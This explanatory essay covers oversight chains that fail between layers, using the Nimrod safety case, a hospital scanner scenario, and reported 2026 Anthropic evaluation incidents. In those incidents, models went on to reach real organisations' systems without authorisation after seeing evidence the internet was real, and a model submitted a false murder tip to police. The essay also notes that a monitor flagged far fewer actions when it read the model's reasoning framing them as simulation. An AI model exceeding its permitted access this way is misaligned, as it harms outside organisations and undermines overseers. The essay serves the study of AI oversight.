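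Silence from a layer in an oversight chain can mean that the layer checked and found no problems, or that it never checked. A regulator who has received no reports about a head-CT tool should therefore find out whether anyone was counting its misses.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. Escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a hot-air duct. The government appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and much of *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concerns the aircraft's safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Three organisations had worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005, and Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

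| Organisation | Its job | What it did, according to Haddon-Cave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BAE Systems, the contractor | Identify and assess the hazards | Left 40% of them "open" and 30% "unclassified", and gave the impression that it had finished |
| The defence ministry's Nimrod team | Manage the work and accept it | Delegated the task to a fairly junior person with too little supervision, and signed it off |
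| QinetiQ, the independent adviser | Check the work for the ministry's team | Endorsed it without reading BAE's reports |

One of the hazards BAE had left open and unclassified came from the hot-air duct. The ministry's team then assessed it and wrongly classed it as tolerable.

Each organisation could take comfort from the other two. BAE could assume that its customer and the adviser would object if the work was poor. The ministry's team had an expert contractor and an adviser who raised no objection. QinetiQ was meant to be a backup check, but it relied on what BAE presented at meetings and didn't read the reports, so its check depended on BAE. They also shared an assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had been flying for over thirty years. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which should have made people question that assumption, but the aircraft kept flying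 with the same basic danger.

If BAE had put the number of open hazards on the first page, the others would have found it hard to sign. But Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE deliberately did not disclose that number at the handover meetings. A standard form can keep people from forgetting to report what they left unchecked, but it does little to stop them from withholding it on purpose, so someone else also has to read the original work.

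### Anthropic's test incidents

In 2026 Anthropic discovered a failure that several parties could have prevented by sharing what they knew. Before releasing a model, the company tests its hacking ability by asking it to break into made-up computer systems. An outside partner, Irregular, built some of these tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models that were supposed to have no internet connection reached the internet during such tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

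| Who | What they knew or believed before the review |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's evaluation staff | Believed the tests had no internet access, and told the models so |
| Irregular | Did not know that the test machines had internet access |
| Anthropic's monitoring staff | Monitored internal coding agents, but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards |
| The models | Received evidence that the internet was real; one stopped on recognising this, and others continued |
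| The organisations affected | At least two of the three had noticed nothing |

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Either could have discovered the misunderstanding by testing the connection before starting. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its security work that spring had also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. If nobody had the job of confirming that the machines were offline, the failure was a gap between layers rather than a hole in one of them.

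The misunderstanding also weakened what could have been the last check, the model itself. If the model had known it might reach real systems, it would have had a clear reason to stop, but its instructions stated that it had no internet access, which gave it a wrong process model. Anthropic now asks partners to give models an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment. The instruction still applies if the people who wrote it are wrong about whether the model has internet access.

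OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records, a review that none of the internal checks had started. It stopped its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by 24 July it had found the three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. The search covered 141,006 test runs.

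To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed some. In August, while assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, staff noticed the missing set and found a fourth incident in it, dating from January. METR had helped expose the incident before reading any of those transcripts, because Anthropic had to work out what to hand over. The record of the January run also showed that the model had tried to abandon the task eight times, a warning that went unnoticed because nobody was watching the run.

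Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. One person spending a minute on each of the 9.2 million would have needed more than 75 working years, so Anthropic could hardly have avoided using AI. But one Claude model was therefore reviewing the work of others, and it may share some of their blind spots.

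The company also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, and that the models appeared to believe everything they reached was part of the exercise. In September, after closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and their reasoning biased. It also regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. Anyone who had designed safeguards around the July explanation needed to know about this correction, just as the hospital needs to know when an audit no longer applies.

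### METR's access, and a false tip to the police

Almost everything in this account comes from Anthropic, although Irregular began its own investigation. METR's investigation should provide an outside view. Under the agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two organizations can agree to extend it. These terms are much better than those for the outside investigation at OpenAI described earlier.

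METR's next two publications about Anthropic, in October and November, covered other subjects, but they show how an auditor can explain the limits of its work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state at the outset that they relied solely on the company's internal report, so readers know that they checked an argument and not the models. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

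Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. This deeper access came with more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An official can tell from this list how much they must take on trust, but can't check the withheld evidence.

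Outside evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed three researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The company denied that safety concerns or speaking out were the reason. The researchers dispute its account, and one, Tomek Korbak, reports being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. With written permission like that in Anthropic's agreement, employees at least know beforehand what they may share.

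One of the less serious failures Anthropic reported in October occurred on 18 July, when the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages and submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, so the last check worked without requiring any knowledge of AI.

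The police nevertheless called the delay unacceptable, as The Business Times reported in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). Some of the 81 days may have gone on finding the submission and some on deciding whom to tell. Better monitoring would shorten the search, and a deadline for notifying those affected would shorten the decision. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the real-world impact of this group of cases as minimal. The police were better placed to judge how a false murder tip can affect an investigation, but they had to know about the tip first.

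### What the remedies can do

The best evidence that it helps to tell the next person what you assumed comes from hospital shift changes. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced a standard handover for junior doctors at nine hospitals. The departing doctor summarised the patient's condition, listed the remaining tasks and explained what might go wrong. The doctor taking over then repeated the main points. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%, and handovers took no longer. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. It also concerned doctors who do the same job and meet in person, whereas an auditor and a regulator may never speak. But having the recipient repeat the message should help anywhere,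 because it reveals what the sender left unclear.

Most of the evidence for change notices comes from accidents in which someone didn't get one, as with the redesign of the 737 MAX's flight software. A notice works only if the person making the change realises that it matters to somebody else. Anthropic's new rule avoids this problem by requiring test partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation, whether or not anyone reports a change. Where such a check is easy, it is safer than waiting for a notice. A hospital could have its software read the scanner's version number from each image file and alert the safety officer when the number changes.

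Making one safety lead responsible for the whole program helped the teams of AI agents. This arrangement can fail, as it did with the Nimrod, when the person the ministry's team put in charge of the safety case was fairly junior and had little supervision. The person responsible needs enough authority to refuse to sign, and someone senior who checks on the work.

Incident reports can be valuable, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover its own incidents within three days. But people don't report most incidents. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the inspector general of the US health department, estimated that hospital staff reported only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In about six cases out of ten, staff hadn't thought the event was something to report. The radiologists in the scanner example made the same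 judgement about each missed bleed. Staff therefore need a list of what to report, and overseers shouldn't treat the number of reports as the number of failures.

Direct access to raw records protects against poor summaries, including an AI system's summary of its own behaviour. After the test incidents, Anthropic tried one of its AI monitors on the transcripts. In the most worrying incident, the monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it saw them without the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could also read the reasoning, in which the model kept describing the environment as a simulation. In another incident, the monitor flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone, and noticed the problem only because the model had written about the harm. So an overseer probably needs to read the actions alone first, and then read them with the reasoning. This takes time, and the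 records may contain confidential information.

Planted faults can test whether a whole chain works. *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a medical company and a surgical gel, then asked three ethics boards to approve tests on patients. Two refused, but the third approved them. The investigators also registered a fake ethics board with the federal health department, which accepted an application from another fake company that named the board. Officials said the department did not check whether the information in such applications was true, though someone who saw that the paperwork had been accepted might well have assumed the department had checked it.

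A handful of tests can't show how often bad research gets approved, but these did show where a made-up company could get through, which inspecting each office's procedures might have missed. But planted faults reveal only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant, and they use up people's time and goodwill.

All these remedies produce more messages, and each message makes the others easier to overlook. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of computer warnings about prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those decisions were probably right, but a doctor who has dismissed many pointless warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it. Anthropic had similar trouble with the practice tasks it uses to train its models. By spring 2026, automated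 monitors were flagging faulty tasks faster than staff could handle the flags, and reviewers wrongly dismissed some as false alarms. The company stopped changing the tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and flagged more than a tenth of the tasks.

A long document can also hide information, because readers may miss the assumption that currently matters even when every assumption is listed. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases had become long and obscure, and wanted them to be short and easy to understand.

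### The scanner update again

The hospital in the scanner example could have caught its failure with a few messages, each sent to someone who could use it:

| From | To | Message | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor | Safety officer, engineer and regulator | The results hold only for the old scanner software | With the audit |
| Engineer | Safety officer | The date of any change to the scanners, the tool or its alert threshold | Before the change |
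| Radiologist | Safety officer | Each bleed the tool missed, with the patient's age | When it happens |
| Safety officer | Radiologists | The patients for whom the tool is currently unreliable | As soon as it is known |
| Safety officer | Manufacturer and regulator | Any pattern in the misses, with counts and dates | As soon as it is known |

Suppose the hospital's engineers make 200 changes a month, and one a year affects the tool. If the safety officer heard about every change, 2,399 of the 2,400 notices each year would be irrelevant. Limiting the notices to changes in the scanners, the tool and the threshold might reduce them to one or two a month, few enough for the officer to follow up.

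If the officer had been told about the update in advance, they could have arranged the earlier-described comparison of old and new images before any patient was at risk. Scanners often keep their raw data only briefly, so someone would have had to save it in advance. Three months of data would include about 150 known bleeds, of which the tool would miss about 18 on the old images and 27 on the new ones. Nine additional misses among the same patients would be reason enough to look for a pattern, and the officer would find that all nine were in patients over eighty, even if nobody had suspected that age mattered.

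If the notice never arrived, the radiologists' reports would be the backup. Suppose they catch and report 80% of the tool's misses, and the officer investigates whenever they report three or more in a month for patients over eighty. While the tool worked normally, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every two years. After the update, the officer would detect the problem within one month about two times in three, and within two months nearly nine times in ten. The radiologists would have only about five misses a month to report before the update and seven after it.

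To find out whether these messages get through, the hospital could plant three old scans of patients over eighty in one month's queue, each with a bleed and no flag, to match the number of extra misses the update caused. Unlike the planted scans that measure individual radiologists, these would have to remain secret until the end of the month, even from the safety officer. Someone with the list would need to intercept the urgent phone calls the scans prompted. If the officer never investigated, the hospital could check whether the radiologists had overlooked the bleeds, found them but not reported them, or sent reports that the officer hadn't read.
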